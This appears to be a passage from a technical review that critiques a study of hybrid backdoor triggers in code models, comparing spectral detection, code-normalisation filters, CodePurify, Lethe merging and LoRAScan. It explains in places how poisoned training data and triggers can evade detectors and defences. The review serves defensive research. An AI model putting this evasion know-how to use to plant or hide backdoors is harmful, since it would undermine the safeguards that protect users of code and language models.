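The detector's recall is much lower for the hybrid than for dead code, but in all six comparisons it is 5.7 to 7.4 points higher for the hybrid than for the signature. The hybrid therefore fails the test for the stealth claim, and its evasion may come from its signature component.

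The hybrid has the highest ASR after cleaning, mainly because it started higher. With encoder outputs at a 1% poisoning rate, cleaning reduced the hybrid's ASR from 89.5% to 82.7% and the signature's from 67.8% to 62.4%, so both kept about 92% of their original ASR. The combination is still useful to an attacker, because after cleaning, the hybrid at a 1% poisoning rate outperformed the signature at 5%.

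The high ASRs after cleaning are unsurprising because many poisoned functions remained. At a 1% poisoning rate, the detector removed about 400 of the 1,649 hybrid functions. At 10%, it left more than 10,000, about six times as many as the 1% attack used.

Recall also depends on how much data the defender removes, since a detector that picked functions at random would have a recall equal to the share it removed. Geng doesn't state that share. If it was the usual 1.5 times the poisoning rate, random removal would find 1.5% of poisoned functions at the lowest rate (1%) and 15% at the highest (10%). The hybrid's recall of 24.3% at the lowest rate would then be about 16 times chance, and its recall of 38.2% at the highest about 2.5 times. The detector may therefore have picked up a real trace of the hybrid at 1%, and the higher recall at 10% doesn't necessarily mean the trace was clearer.

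Dead code left a strong trace alone but a weak one in the hybrid, which is hard to explain. Geng's explanation is that signature triggers leave no obvious spectral features because they are a natural part of code. That could explain the low recall on the signature, but not why adding a signature weakens the dead code's trace. In the toy model, the hybrid would be at least as visible as dead code unless the shifts cancelled or the model stopped relying on the dead code. It would be odd for the model to stop relying on the dead code, because dead code was the more effective trigger on its own and models tend to rely on the easier component.

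The table also shows a puzzling pattern in which the ASR after cleaning with encoder outputs was lower when more dead-code functions remained. At the 1% rate, about 125 remained and the ASR was 12.3%, while at the 10% rate, about 280 remained and the ASR was 3.5%. The trigger may have been unusually weak in the functions that remained at 10%, or the difference may come from chance in training. Geng used one random seed, so the results are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

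### A bound that doesn't predict evasion

Geng's upper bound on the hybrid's detection rate, where γs and γd are the rates for the signature and the dead code alone, is

1 − (1 − γs)(1 − γd).

With the encoder recalls at a 1% poisoning rate, this upper bound is 1 − 0.814 × 0.076, or 93.8%. The measured recall of 24.3% satisfies the bound, but so would any recall up to 93.8%. At poisoning rates of 5% and 10%, the bounds are 96.9% and 98.8%.

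The expression is the chance that at least one of two independent detectors finds a sample. A spectral defence removes whole training samples, so if dead code gets a function flagged, its altered signature is deleted too. This counts against Geng's argument that if the defence detects one component, the other may still escape and keep the backdoor working.

The formula doesn't hold as a general upper limit either. In the toy model at a poisoning rate of 3%, each trigger alone adds a variance of about 1.2, below the clean data's 1.5. A defender who removed 4.5% of the samples would then find about 4.5% of the poisoned ones, no better than chance, and the formula would put the limit for the hybrid at about 9%. But the stacked pair adds a variance of about 2.3, which makes it the leading direction, and the defender would find nearly every poisoned sample.

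### Whether the detector was well configured

A spectral detector's settings can decide whether it works, and Geng does not report two of the most important, the number of singular directions and the share of data removed. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, from October 2025, shows how much these can matter. It tested 28 configurations against nine attacks on models that summarise Python functions. Each attack used one of three trigger types (fixed dead code, grammar-generated dead code, or adaptive triggers that vary with the function) at one of three poisoning rates. The detector used 1 to 50 directions, took its representations from CodeBERT or CodeT5, and removed 10% or 15% of the data.

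| Poisoning rate | Fewer than 10 directions (mean ASR after cleaning, %) | 10 or more directions (mean ASR after cleaning, %) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.8 ± 3.2 | 10.8 ± 6.8 |
| 5% | 75.9 ± 11.7 | 82.2 ± 10.4 |
| 10% | 90.1 ± 7.9 | 91.7 ± 6.4 |

At a poisoning rate of 1%, detectors using up to three directions failed almost completely, while those using at least ten usually removed the backdoor. The toy model suggests that this is because a trigger in 1% of the samples adds little variance, so its direction may rank below several directions of ordinary variation between functions. The study concludes that fewer directions work better at higher poisoning rates, but the differences at those rates are small and the confidence intervals overlap heavily.

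The usual configuration for code uses ten directions and removes a share of samples equal to 1.5 times the poisoning rate. In five of the nine attacks, another configuration left a lower ASR. The difference was largest for grammar-generated dead code at a 5% poisoning rate, where the ASR after cleaning was 100% with the usual configuration and 4.3% with the best. For the same trigger at a 10% poisoning rate, even the best configuration left an ASR of 99%.

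A real defender could not easily match these best results, because the researchers chose each configuration after retraining the model and measuring its response to the trigger, which a defender would not have. They also removed at least 10% of the data, so when only 1% was poisoned, they discarded at least nine clean functions for every poisoned one. The removal did little harm to the summaries, as the choice of settings changed the BLEU score by about a point or less on average.

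Geng's detector found 92.4% of the dead-code functions at a 1% poisoning rate, so it worked well for that trigger, but the same configuration may not suit another. In the 2025 study, CodeBERT's representations gave better results against dead code and CodeT5's against adaptive triggers. Geng tested only one configuration and described it incompletely, so the conclusion that spectral defences are "nearly ineffective" against the hybrid is too broad. A fairer comparison would run all three triggers through detectors with one to 50 directions, removing the same share of data each time.

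Ordinary properties of code, such as length, can also affect the scores. When the detector used CodeBERT at a 1% poisoning rate, the adaptive-trigger functions it missed averaged 114 tokens, compared with 92 for those it found. With CodeT5, the missed functions were shorter, averaging 74 tokens compared with 102 for the others. A trigger that changes a function's length or structure may therefore change its score in ways unrelated to the backdoor.

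Recall was an unreliable measure of a defence's success. Its rank correlation with the reduction in ASR was only 0.31 across all configurations, compared with 0.76 for the share of the remaining data that was clean. Removing more data raises recall even when the samples are chosen at random, but random removal doesn't change the proportion of poisoned samples. At a 1% poisoning rate the two measures were about equally good (0.86 and 0.87), but at 5% and 10% recall had almost no correlation with the reduction in ASR. Geng's recall figures are therefore most informative at 1%.

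Even the share of clean data does not fully determine the attack success rate (ASR) after retraining. At a 5% poisoning rate, about 0.17% of the data left after the best cleaning contained the fixed trigger, and its ASR was still 28%. For the adaptive trigger, about 0.33% of the remaining data was poisoned, yet the ASR was zero.

A smaller test on Qwen2.5-Coder, a more recent model with 1.5 billion parameters, had mixed results at a 1% poisoning rate. Going from 10 to 50 directions reduced the ASR from 100% to 50% for grammar-generated dead code and from 25% to 12.5% for adaptive triggers, but the fixed trigger stayed at 100%. All these ASRs are multiples of 12.5%, so they may come from very few test inputs.

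### Evasion with a single trigger family

If one trigger family can evade a spectral detector alone, a hybrid's evasion is weak evidence that the combination matters. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) provides a single-family control with AFRAIDOOR, an attack that only renames identifiers. A small separate model chooses names that push each function towards the attacker's target, so the names differ between functions.

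Yang and colleagues expected this to hide the attack because renaming makes smaller edits than adding a block of code, the new names already move the function towards the target, and the variation stops poisoned functions from clustering. They compared AFRAIDOOR with the two kinds of dead code at a 5% poisoning rate, using CodeBERT's encoder output and one, two or three singular directions. The table gives average results for detectors that removed as many functions as the attacker had poisoned.

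| Task | AFRAIDOOR (found, %) | Fixed dead code (found, %) | Grammar-generated dead code (found, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code summaries | 1.4 | 94.7 | 95.0 |
| Method names | 29.8 | 89.3 | 74.5 |

On code summarization, the detector found AFRAIDOOR's poisoned functions far less often than Geng's detector found the hybrid's, although the programming languages and possibly the settings differed. AFRAIDOOR also kept almost all its attack success when the defender removed suspicious training samples and test inputs. On CodeBERT, its ASR fell from 98.5% to 96.4%, while the fixed trigger's fell from 100% to 8.3%.

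Geng's signature trigger, in one of its two descriptions, also renames a parameter and varies the name between functions. Both studies would be consistent with varied renaming leaving a faint trace and repeated dead code leaving a strong one. Dead code can also escape detection when it is rare enough. In Yang and colleagues' tests on code summaries, the detector found 91% of grammar-generated triggers at a poisoning rate of 1% and none at 0.5%. The toy model predicts such a sudden change when a trigger's variance drops below that of the clean data. By contrast, the detector found 89% of fixed dead-code triggers even at 0.5%.

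*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes an earlier attack on image models, in which the single trigger is not visible in the training images. In most of the tested pairs of classes, a spectral detector found none of the 100 poisoned images, even though it could flag 135 images and was given the class to examine. In the worst case for the attacker, it found almost half. The poisoned images were not well separated from the clean ones in the model's representations.

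AFRAIDOOR's advantage disappeared under different settings. When *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* tested adaptive triggers of this kind, the detector's usual configuration reduced their ASR to zero at poisoning rates of 1% and 5%. At 5%, fixed dead code still had an ASR of 98% and grammar-generated dead code 100%, which reversed the earlier ranking. The later study used more directions and removed more data, but it did not isolate the cause of the reversal. Low recall in one experiment therefore does not show that a trigger, whether it has one component or two, will evade detection under other settings.

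### Varying the trigger between samples

The toy model's split arrangement has a counterpart in work on image classifiers. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) questioned the assumption that poisoned and clean samples always form separate groups in a model's representations. They call this assumption latent separability, and spectral detection and several related defences depend on it.

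They saw two likely causes of the separation. The model learns an excessively strong signal for the trigger, and it classifies poisoned samples through a separate shortcut that ignores the rest of the image. To weaken both, their attacks keep the correct label on some training images that carry the trigger, so the model can't rely on the trigger alone. The poisoned images also carry different, weakened parts of the trigger, and the attacker uses a stronger version only after training.

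One version of the attack, which resembles splitting, uses four small patches, puts only one in each altered training image, and shows two together at test time. With 150 mislabelled images in CIFAR-10, its ASR was 97.5%. Spectral detection found 10% of those images, compared with 98% for an ordinary one-patch attack. SPECTRE, a stronger detector based on robust statistics, found none, although it found at least 96% of the poisoned images in six earlier attacks.

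The other version blends a faint pattern into the image. Qi and colleagues tested its two components separately against SPECTRE, again with 150 mislabelled images.

| Method | ASR before cleaning (%) | Poisoned images found (%) | ASR after cleaning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary blended trigger | 89.0 | 96.4 | 5.7 |
| Varied, weakened triggers only | 89.0 | 67.3 | 9.1 |
| Correctly labelled images only | 52.1 | 28.0 | 32.5 |
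| Both | 76.5 | 6.9 | 69.0 |

Varying and weakening the trigger helped the attacker avoid detection, but SPECTRE still found two-thirds of the poisoned images. The correctly labelled images reduced detection more but also greatly lowered attack success. Combining the two methods gave the attacker the best result after cleaning. The four-patch attack also used both methods, so its low detection rates can't be attributed to splitting the trigger alone.

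The correctly labelled images resemble the partial examples that teach an all-required backdoor, because both pair part of the trigger with a normal output. A hybrid trained with partial examples might therefore leave a weaker trace than one trained only on stacked samples. That benefit would come from the extra training examples, not from the use of two trigger families. Qi and colleagues did not test this, and each of their triggers belongs to a single family.

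The attacks also became much easier to detect when they used as many as 1,000 mislabelled images, because the model learned a strong trigger signal despite the correctly labelled examples. The toy model has a similar limit, since enough poisoned samples make even a split trigger the leading direction.

An attacker could split a hybrid code trigger by putting the signature change in some functions and the dead code in others. Each trigger would then have fewer training examples. In the image experiments with ten triggers, this greatly reduced attack success at low poisoning rates. A detector that uses more singular directions might still find both groups. Geng's hybrid instead puts both components in every poisoned function, the arrangement that gives the strongest trace in the toy model.

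## Defences aimed at one trigger type and defences that are not

Geng's third claim is that hybrid triggers resist defences built for one trigger type. Whether they resist a given defence depends on what it removes and how the model responds to what is left. Trigger-agnostic defences, which do not depend on the trigger's form, have worked against some backdoors with more than one trigger.

### What type-specific defences depend on

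Dead-code removal uses static analysis, which examines a program without running it, to prove that some of the code has no effect. Ye and colleagues list three checks: a reachability check finds branches that can never run, a liveness check finds values that nothing reads later, and an unused-variable check finds variables that nothing uses. A reachability check would catch one of Geng's two versions of the dead code, the branch that never runs, but not the other, the assignment to a new variable. All three checks fail when the analysis can't prove that the code has no effect, as with the sine condition that a compiler left in place.

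Identifier normalisation replaces every name with a standard one throughout its scope, so it works only against triggers that depend on how names are spelled. It would remove Geng's renamed parameter, but not the Boolean parameter that Geng's trigger also makes sure is present in Java code. A tool can't safely delete an added parameter unless it can also change every caller. Normalisation probably also makes code summaries worse, because it removes the names programmers chose to describe what the code does.

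Comment stripping is simpler because a parser can identify comments, so the tool doesn't need to detect suspicious text. It doesn't affect triggers in the code itself, and it discards any useful information in the comments.

A search for unusual tokens relies on the trigger reading unnaturally. ONION, a text filter of this kind, deletes one word at a time and checks whether the remaining text becomes much more predictable to a language model. In the *LoRAScan* tests of five attacks on chat models, ONION rejected 72.1% of triggered prompts and passed 94.4% of clean ones. Each attack supplied a fifth of the triggered prompts, so the 27.9% that ONION missed came from at least two attacks.

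Human review also catches some trigger types more easily than others. Ye and colleagues asked two groups of ten people with computer science backgrounds to pick out poisoned functions, and took a majority vote in each group. The groups found 92% and 100% of the functions with dead code, 50% and 67% of those with a suffix added to names, and 42% and 50% of those with a rarer but equivalent code pattern. Judging by the percentages, each trigger type had only about twelve poisoned functions, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact figures.

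A reviewer who rejects a function rejects every trigger in it, as spectral detection does, so adding dead code to a signature trigger probably makes the attack easier to catch. The less visible trigger can help a hybrid only when the defence edits part of the sample and keeps the rest.

### How often a hybrid survives cleaning

Suppose a cleaning tool removes dead code from 90% of inputs and, independently, neutralises the signature cue in 30%. Suppose also that any component that survives always works.

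| Backdoor | Calculation | Inputs on which it survives |
|---|---|---|
| Dead code alone | 1 − 0.9 | 10% |
| Signature alone | 1 − 0.3 | 70% |
| Any-one hybrid | 1 − 0.9 × 0.3 | 73% |
| All-required hybrid | 0.1 × 0.7 | 7% |

The any-one hybrid beats the signature alone by only three points, which come from inputs where the tool neutralises the signature but misses the dead code. The all-required hybrid does worse than either component. A model that relies almost entirely on one component would be close to 70% if that component is the signature and 10% if it is the dead code.

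The any-one figure of 73% assumes that the tool's two kinds of failure are independent. It could be as low as 70% if both kinds tend to occur on the same functions, perhaps because the tool can't parse them. The figure rises to 80% if the two kinds never overlap.

Combining triggers helps more when the components are equally vulnerable. If the tool independently removes each component from half the inputs, an any-one hybrid survives on 75% of inputs, compared with 50% for each component alone. The attacker gains most from not having to guess which defence will be used. Suppose the defender is equally likely to use a perfect dead-code filter or a perfect signature neutraliser. A single component then has a 50% chance of surviving, while an any-one hybrid always survives and an all-required hybrid never does.

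A defender can remove most of this advantage by using both tools. If each tool removes the trigger type it targets from 90% of inputs, an any-one hybrid survives on 19% of inputs, compared with 10% for either component alone.

If a filter instead deletes all the dead code from the training data, the poisoned functions contain only the signature change. The model then learns an ordinary signature backdoor from the same number of samples, and the hybrid does as well as the signature alone. The attack would do worse if the attacker had also added examples with only part of the trigger to teach the model that every part is required. After filtering, some functions with only the signature change would be paired with the normal output and others with the attacker's.

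### What happens when a pair loses a component

Ye and colleagues tested how a code model trained on two triggers responds to only one. They poisoned CodeBERT's training data for defect detection with pairs of coding-style patterns, then gave each model functions with both patterns or only one. The table below shows the results at a 5% poisoning rate for pairs that include an increment written out in full.

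| Pattern paired with the increment | Both (ASR, %) | Paired pattern only (ASR, %) | Increment only (ASR, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camel-case names | 92.2 | 56.4 | 72.3 |
| Pascal-case names | 99.4 | 94.3 | 37.6 |
| Names starting with an underscore | 100 | 99.5 | 27.7 |
| Do-while loops | 85.9 | 84.8 | 43.7 |
| Rearranged "for" loops | 79.6 | 80.2 | 21.9 |

The first three pairs are hybrids because they combine a naming trigger with a change to a code pattern. In every pair except the first, the paired pattern alone did nearly as well as both together, and the increment alone did far worse. The backdoor relied mostly on one component, as in several image and language models.

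This reliance made the hybrids fragile. A model trained on the increment alone had an ASR of 73% or 77% at this poisoning rate, depending on which of two conflicting tables is correct. When the model was also trained on underscore names, the increment by itself reached only 27.7%. If a defender standardised the names in incoming code, an attacker would therefore succeed far more often with the increment alone than with the hybrid. When the stronger loop pattern was the trigger that remained, it did about as well as in a model trained on it alone, so the pair gave no extra resistance in that case either.

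The same experiments contain some evidence of synergy at a 1% poisoning rate. Do-while loops alone succeeded on 31.7% of inputs, and three kinds of increment alone succeeded on 6% to 11%. If the triggers acted independently, the pairs would succeed on 36% to 39%. They succeeded on 47% to 75%, though some figures differ between tables. However, in models trained on these pairs, the do-while loop alone succeeded on 44% to 60% of inputs, so most of the gain didn't require the increment at test time. Training on the pair may have helped the model learn the loop pattern, or the run trained on the loop alone may have scored low by chance. The percentages are consistent with test sets of roughly a hundred functions.

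Loops and increments both belong to the pattern-replacement family. At the same 1% rate, all three cross-family pairs fell short of the independence baseline. This is consistent with the earlier finding that similar triggers reinforce each other, while dissimilar ones mostly have little effect on each other.

### Changing the trigger family without combining anything

An attacker who expects a dead-code filter can use a trigger that contains no dead code, such as an equivalent-code pattern. These patterns are therefore a useful control for hybrid triggers, because testing them shows how much resistance comes from switching trigger type alone.

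Ye and colleagues asked ten language models to rewrite poisoned functions in a standard style, using 100 functions per attack, and counted how often this disrupted the trigger.

| Trigger | Range over ten models (disrupted, %) | Average (disrupted, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Dead code | 93–100 | 98.6 |
| AFRAIDOOR's optimised names | 92–100 | 97.4 |
| Suffix added to names | 78–99 | 95.1 |
| Equivalent-code patterns | 48–77 | 63.5 |

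If an attacker combined dead code with the name suffix, and the rewriting disrupted each independently at its average rate, at least one would survive in about 6% of functions (1 − 0.986 × 0.951). An equivalent-code pattern alone survived in about 36%. These figures count surviving triggers rather than successful attacks, but switching to the equivalent-code pattern improved survival much more than this combination would. An added parameter might survive rewriting better than a suffix, because a careful rewriter would try not to change how other code calls the function.

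Model size did not reliably predict how well the rewriting worked. Llama 3 70B disrupted the most equivalent-code patterns, at 77%. Ye and colleagues call Qwen2.5-14B the most effective model against these patterns, but its 48% disruption rate is the lowest in their table.

Equivalent-code triggers were also harder to find with four detectors that examine a model's internal activity. On StarCoder, a code model with 3 billion parameters, the detectors found an average of 21% of these poisoned samples, compared with 54% to 62% for the three other attacks. On CodeT5, they found 18%, compared with 52% to 66%. But equivalent-code triggers were less effective than dead code when few samples were poisoned. In defect detection with CodeBERT, they had an ASR of 70.5% at a 1% poisoning rate, compared with 99.8% for dead code. At 5%, the figures were 93.2% and 99.7%.

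One defence specific to code-style triggers is to convert all code to one style. At a 5% poisoning rate, the rearranged "for" loop had an attack success rate of 89.1%. Converting such loops to another variant reduced it to 7.2%, but standardising on "while" loops left it at 89.0%. The second result is a little surprising, because that conversion should also have changed the rearranged "for" loops. The converter may not have recognised them, or the model may have learned a feature that survived the conversion.

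Standardising on the trigger's own style raised the attack success rate to 99.2%. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the trigger spreading through the data, but that explanation is hard to reconcile with another of their experiments, in which the average attack success rate fell below 50% when 60% of the clean samples already contained the trigger.

### Ten triggers against general-purpose defences

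Li, He and colleagues tested several trigger-agnostic defences on image models that contained ten triggers planted by parallel poisoning. They gave each removal method 500 clean images. The table shows the average ASR over the ten triggers.

| Defence | Shared target (ASR, %) | Next-class target (ASR, %) | Random targets (ASR, %) | Clean accuracy, shared target (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.2 | 82.5 | 88.3 | 94.0 |
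| Fine-tuning | 79.9 | 70.3 | 86.3 | 91.4 |
| Fine-pruning | 65.1 | 64.3 | 80.1 | 83.0 |
| Distillation | 30.8 | 53.5 | 62.9 | 85.5 |
| Neuron pruning | 9.7 | 67.5 | 79.1 | 85.3 |
| Anti-Backdoor Model | 23.7 | 49.3 | 68.1 | 89.5 |

Fine-tuning continues training the model on clean images. Fine-pruning does the same after removing neurons that clean images rarely activate. Distillation trains the model to match the internal attention patterns of a cleaner model. Neuron pruning worked best when all the triggers shared a target, but accuracy fell by almost nine points.

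Some triggers survived better than the averages suggest. The sinusoidal trigger SIG still succeeded on 42.9% of images after neuron pruning, the Dynamic trigger on 68.4% after distillation, and Blend on 99.1% after fine-tuning. Li, He and colleagues write that no method completely removed any of the ten triggers, although in their results neuron pruning reduced OnePixel's attack success rate to zero.

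They did not run the same defences on models with a single trigger. SIG might have survived neuron pruning just as well without the other nine triggers. In that case, combining them gave the attacker a choice of triggers but no extra protection for any of them.

Four detectors did well at recognising models with ten triggers when all ten had the same target. Their AUROC fell by nearly 50% with next-class targets and by about 40% with random ones, probably because detectors such as Neural Cleanse rely on one class being unusually easy to reach. When triggers lead to every class, there is no normal class for comparison, and the smallest changes Neural Cleanse found followed no clear pattern.

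A single trigger with a next-class target would also create a shortcut to every class, so the detectors may have failed because of the choice of targets. They succeeded when the ten triggers shared a target, which shows that using ten triggers isn't enough to defeat them. Geng's hybrid has one target, the marker phrase, so the shared-target results are more relevant to it. They are indirect evidence, though, because none of these defence tests used triggers stacked in the same image.

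Combining defences looked promising in preliminary tests. Li, He and colleagues used an unlearning step to expose the backdoor, then applied a removal method such as fine-tuning or neuron pruning. ASR fell to 3% or less, with clean accuracy above 90%.

### CodePurify and triggers that hide each other

CodePurify, the defence by Mu and colleagues, cleans the inputs to a code model. It can be used without knowing the trigger, but it assumes that the trigger is an identifier or a statement. It masks each identifier and each statement in turn and records how much the model's confidence in its original answer changes. Masking almost any statement in a clean function changes the confidence somewhat, whereas in a poisoned function most of the change comes from masking the trigger. In one example, masking the trigger changed the model's confidence by 0.68 and reversed its answer, while masking any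 other statement made little difference.

CodePurify measures this concentration with entropy, which is low when one element accounts for most of the change. If the entropy is below a threshold, CodePurify replaces the most suspicious element with code that CodeBERT predicts would fit there. The published formula can't produce an entropy as low as the suggested threshold of 0.1 for a function with more than one element, so the implementation presumably scales the scores first. Mu and colleagues tested CodePurify in 48 attack settings and report that, compared with the best existing defence in each of three tasks, it reduced average ASR by 40%, 40% and 12%.

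An any-one hybrid could be a serious problem for this method. When CodePurify masks either the dead code or the signature, the other keeps the backdoor active, so the model's confidence hardly changes. Neither component looks suspicious, and the function passes as clean. Either component would have stood out alone, so the hybrid would be more resistant than either.

By contrast, masking either component of an all-required hybrid deactivates the backdoor, so both look suspicious, and replacing one is enough to disable it. CodePurify could catch any-one hybrids by masking elements in pairs, but this would take many more queries to the model, since a function with 40 elements has 780 pairs to mask, compared with 40 single elements.

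Some single-family triggers might also escape CodePurify. When it masks a statement, it leaves reserved keywords visible to preserve the code's structure. The keywords that mark an unusual loop would therefore remain, and masking the rest of the statement might not deactivate the backdoor.

### Diluting the backdoor in a model's weights

Lethe, the defence by Chen and colleagues, doesn't search for a trigger at all. The defender fine-tunes a clean copy of the original language model on about 10% of the training data, then merges it with the backdoored model. In the simplest form, the merged weights are

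θ = t · θ_clean + (1 − t) · θ_backdoored,

where t is the clean model's share. By default, Lethe interpolates along an arc instead of a straight line. It also adds dictionary definitions of keywords to each prompt, which should draw the model's attention away from the trigger.

Chen and colleagues tested Lethe against the Composite Backdoor Attack, which plants an all-required backdoor.

| Task and model | No defence (ASR, %) | Fine-tuning (ASR, %) | Distillation (ASR, %) | Lethe (ASR, %) |
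|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion, GPT2-XL | 74.9 | 22.6 | 11.0 | 3.6 |
| Emotion, Llama-2 | 100 | 100 | 17.1 | 3.1 |
| Emotion, DeepSeek-R1 | 100 | 96.2 | 54.9 | 1.2 |
| Sentiment, GPT2-XL | 100 | 100 | 29.7 | 3.6 |
| Sentiment, Llama-2 | 100 | 100 | 12.9 | 6.6 |
| Sentiment, DeepSeek-R1 | 100 | 88.0 | 45.9 | 3.3 |

Lethe had the lowest ASR in every row. Clean accuracy changed by −1.6 to +2.5 points. Most of the benefit came from merging. On the emotion task, merging alone left ASRs of 4.7%, 12.9% and 1.8% on the three models, while the added definitions alone left 61.9%, 98.2% and 100%.

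Fine-tuning usually failed against the composite attack, but this is not clear evidence that multiple triggers make a backdoor resistant to fine-tuning. It reduced the ASR to between 0.3% and 24% for another attack that Chen and colleagues describe as multi-trigger, which poisons a model's early layers. How the attacker plants a backdoor may matter more than the number of triggers.

Lethe held up fairly well against an attacker who adjusted the backdoored weights in advance to counteract the merging. It left an ASR of between 8.6% and 15.3% on five models, which is higher than without the adjustment but still low.

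A defence that works against an all-required backdoor might not work against an any-one hybrid. Suppose merging halves the weights in the simplified model used earlier, which has a threshold of 5. Each component of an all-required backdoor has a weight below 5, so the pair's total is below 10. Halving brings it below 5, and the backdoor stops working. Each component of an any-one backdoor has a weight above 5, so the pair's total is above 10 and still exceeds the threshold after halving. A single trigger would survive only if its original weight were above 10. Real networks don't add up cues so neatly, but this is a plausible way for a hybrid to resist a defence that ignores trigger types. Researchers could test it by running Lethe on any-one hybrids and on their components.

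### Detecting spikes inside an adapter

*LoRAScan*, from 2026, protects users who download an adapter, a small set of extra weights that specialises a trusted language model. Each part of the adapter first compresses the model's internal activations into a few dimensions. Triggered prompts tend to produce a sharp spike there at a small number of word positions. If M is the largest activation in a prompt and ā is the average, the spike score is

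s = M · log(1 + M/ā).

The defender runs 40 clean prompts through the adapter, selects the 5% of its attachment points where the score varies least, and sets a limit well above the normal range. The system rejects any prompt whose average score exceeds the limit. It rejected 98.5% of triggered prompts when it monitored these stable points, 81.2% when it monitored all points, and 54.9% when it monitored a random 5%.

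A hybrid trigger would evade this score only if its components split the effect. In a 100-word prompt with a normal activation of 1, a single spike of 10 gives a score of about 23. Two spikes of 10 give almost the same score, but two spikes of 5 give less than 9. An all-required backdoor might produce smaller spikes, since neither component has to activate the backdoor alone, although the model could also produce one large spike once both components have appeared.

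*LoRAScan* tested its detector on 75 adapters and five attacks, including a composite attack that requires all of its triggers and an attack that plants several independent triggers. The detector rejected 98.5% of 12,475 triggered prompts and passed 96.6% of clean ones. The paper gives no separate figures for each attack, but each supplied 2,495 prompts and the detector missed about 188 in total. Even if every miss came from one attack, such as the composite, the detector rejected more than 92% of that attack's prompts.

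The adapters come from the BackdoorLLM benchmark, and it is uncertain whether its composite backdoors need every component. The method also requires access to the adapter's internal activations, and an attacker could try to train a backdoor that produces smoother activations.

### Removing a trigger without removing the backdoor

Even a defence that stops the original trigger completely may leave the model vulnerable. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* studied this in image classifiers. The researchers averaged a model's internal features over triggered images and subtracted the average over clean ones to find the direction in which the trigger shifts an image's features. They then made small changes to each test image so that its features moved in that direction and the model predicted the attacker's class. They call these changes alternative triggers because the changes look different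 from the original trigger but appear to use the same backdoor.

The repair method BAN fine-tunes a model while disturbing its neurons. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the original triggers' ASR to between 8% and 21%, but alternative triggers still had ASRs of 74% to 87%. After distillation, the original triggers had ASRs of 7% to 10%, and the alternatives 63% to 85%. The alternatives' ASRs are below the figure of more than 90% in the paper's introduction but far above chance.

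The researchers also retrained the models on correctly labelled images containing the exact trigger, assuming that the defender had recovered it. This brought the original trigger's ASR close to chance in most cases, but alternative triggers often still worked. Retraining on alternative triggers did not solve the problem either, as three of the four attacks on CIFAR-10 still had ASRs above 95% afterwards.

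Part of this success may be unrelated to the backdoor. Small, carefully optimised changes can also fool ordinary image classifiers, and here the researchers could change each pixel by up to an eighth of its full range. A model that never had a backdoor is therefore an important comparison. There is some evidence that the direction is real, because before any repair, moving an image's features 60% of the way along it raised the probability of the attacker's class from about 7% to about 90%.

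The optimisation was specific to each image and model, so the attacker needs more access and effort than with a ready-made trigger. It would also be harder with code, where each change must leave a working program.

Stripping both components of a hybrid trigger from every input hides the backdoor but leaves it in the model. Retraining against one component may leave the other working. After retraining, a defender should test both components and search for other patterns that produce the same output.

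The same finding makes detection easier, because a defender doesn't have to reconstruct the attacker's exact trigger. Any pattern that reliably activates the backdoor is a warning sign, so finding one component of an any-one hybrid, or even an approximation of it, could be enough. The defender does have to aim the search at a particular class, because when the researchers looked for changes that would cause any mistake, the attacker's class was among the least common results.

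### What a fair test needs

A fair test of Geng's claim would start with three models, one trained with the dead-code trigger, one with the signature change and one with both, using equal numbers of poisoned samples. Each would be tested against the same defences at the same settings. For each defence, the hybrid's ASR should be compared with the higher of the two single-trigger ASRs. A fourth model with an equivalent-code trigger would show whether the attacker could do better by switching to another trigger family.

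The test should clean the training data in one set of runs and the test inputs in another, because a hybrid can behave very differently in the two cases. It should also establish the hybrid's activation rule before applying any defence.

At least one run should use a layered defence, such as dead-code removal followed by identifier normalisation and then a trigger-agnostic method. Testing only one filter at a time could overstate how well the hybrid resists a defender who combines filters.

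Each ASR should also be reported with a measure of how the defence affects clean inputs. For a summariser, this is the quality of its summaries of ordinary functions when the same defence is applied to a model without a backdoor. For a filter that rejects prompts, it is the false alarm rate. At *LoRAScan*'s pass rate of 96.6%, a service that handles 10,000 clean prompts a day would refuse about 340 of them.
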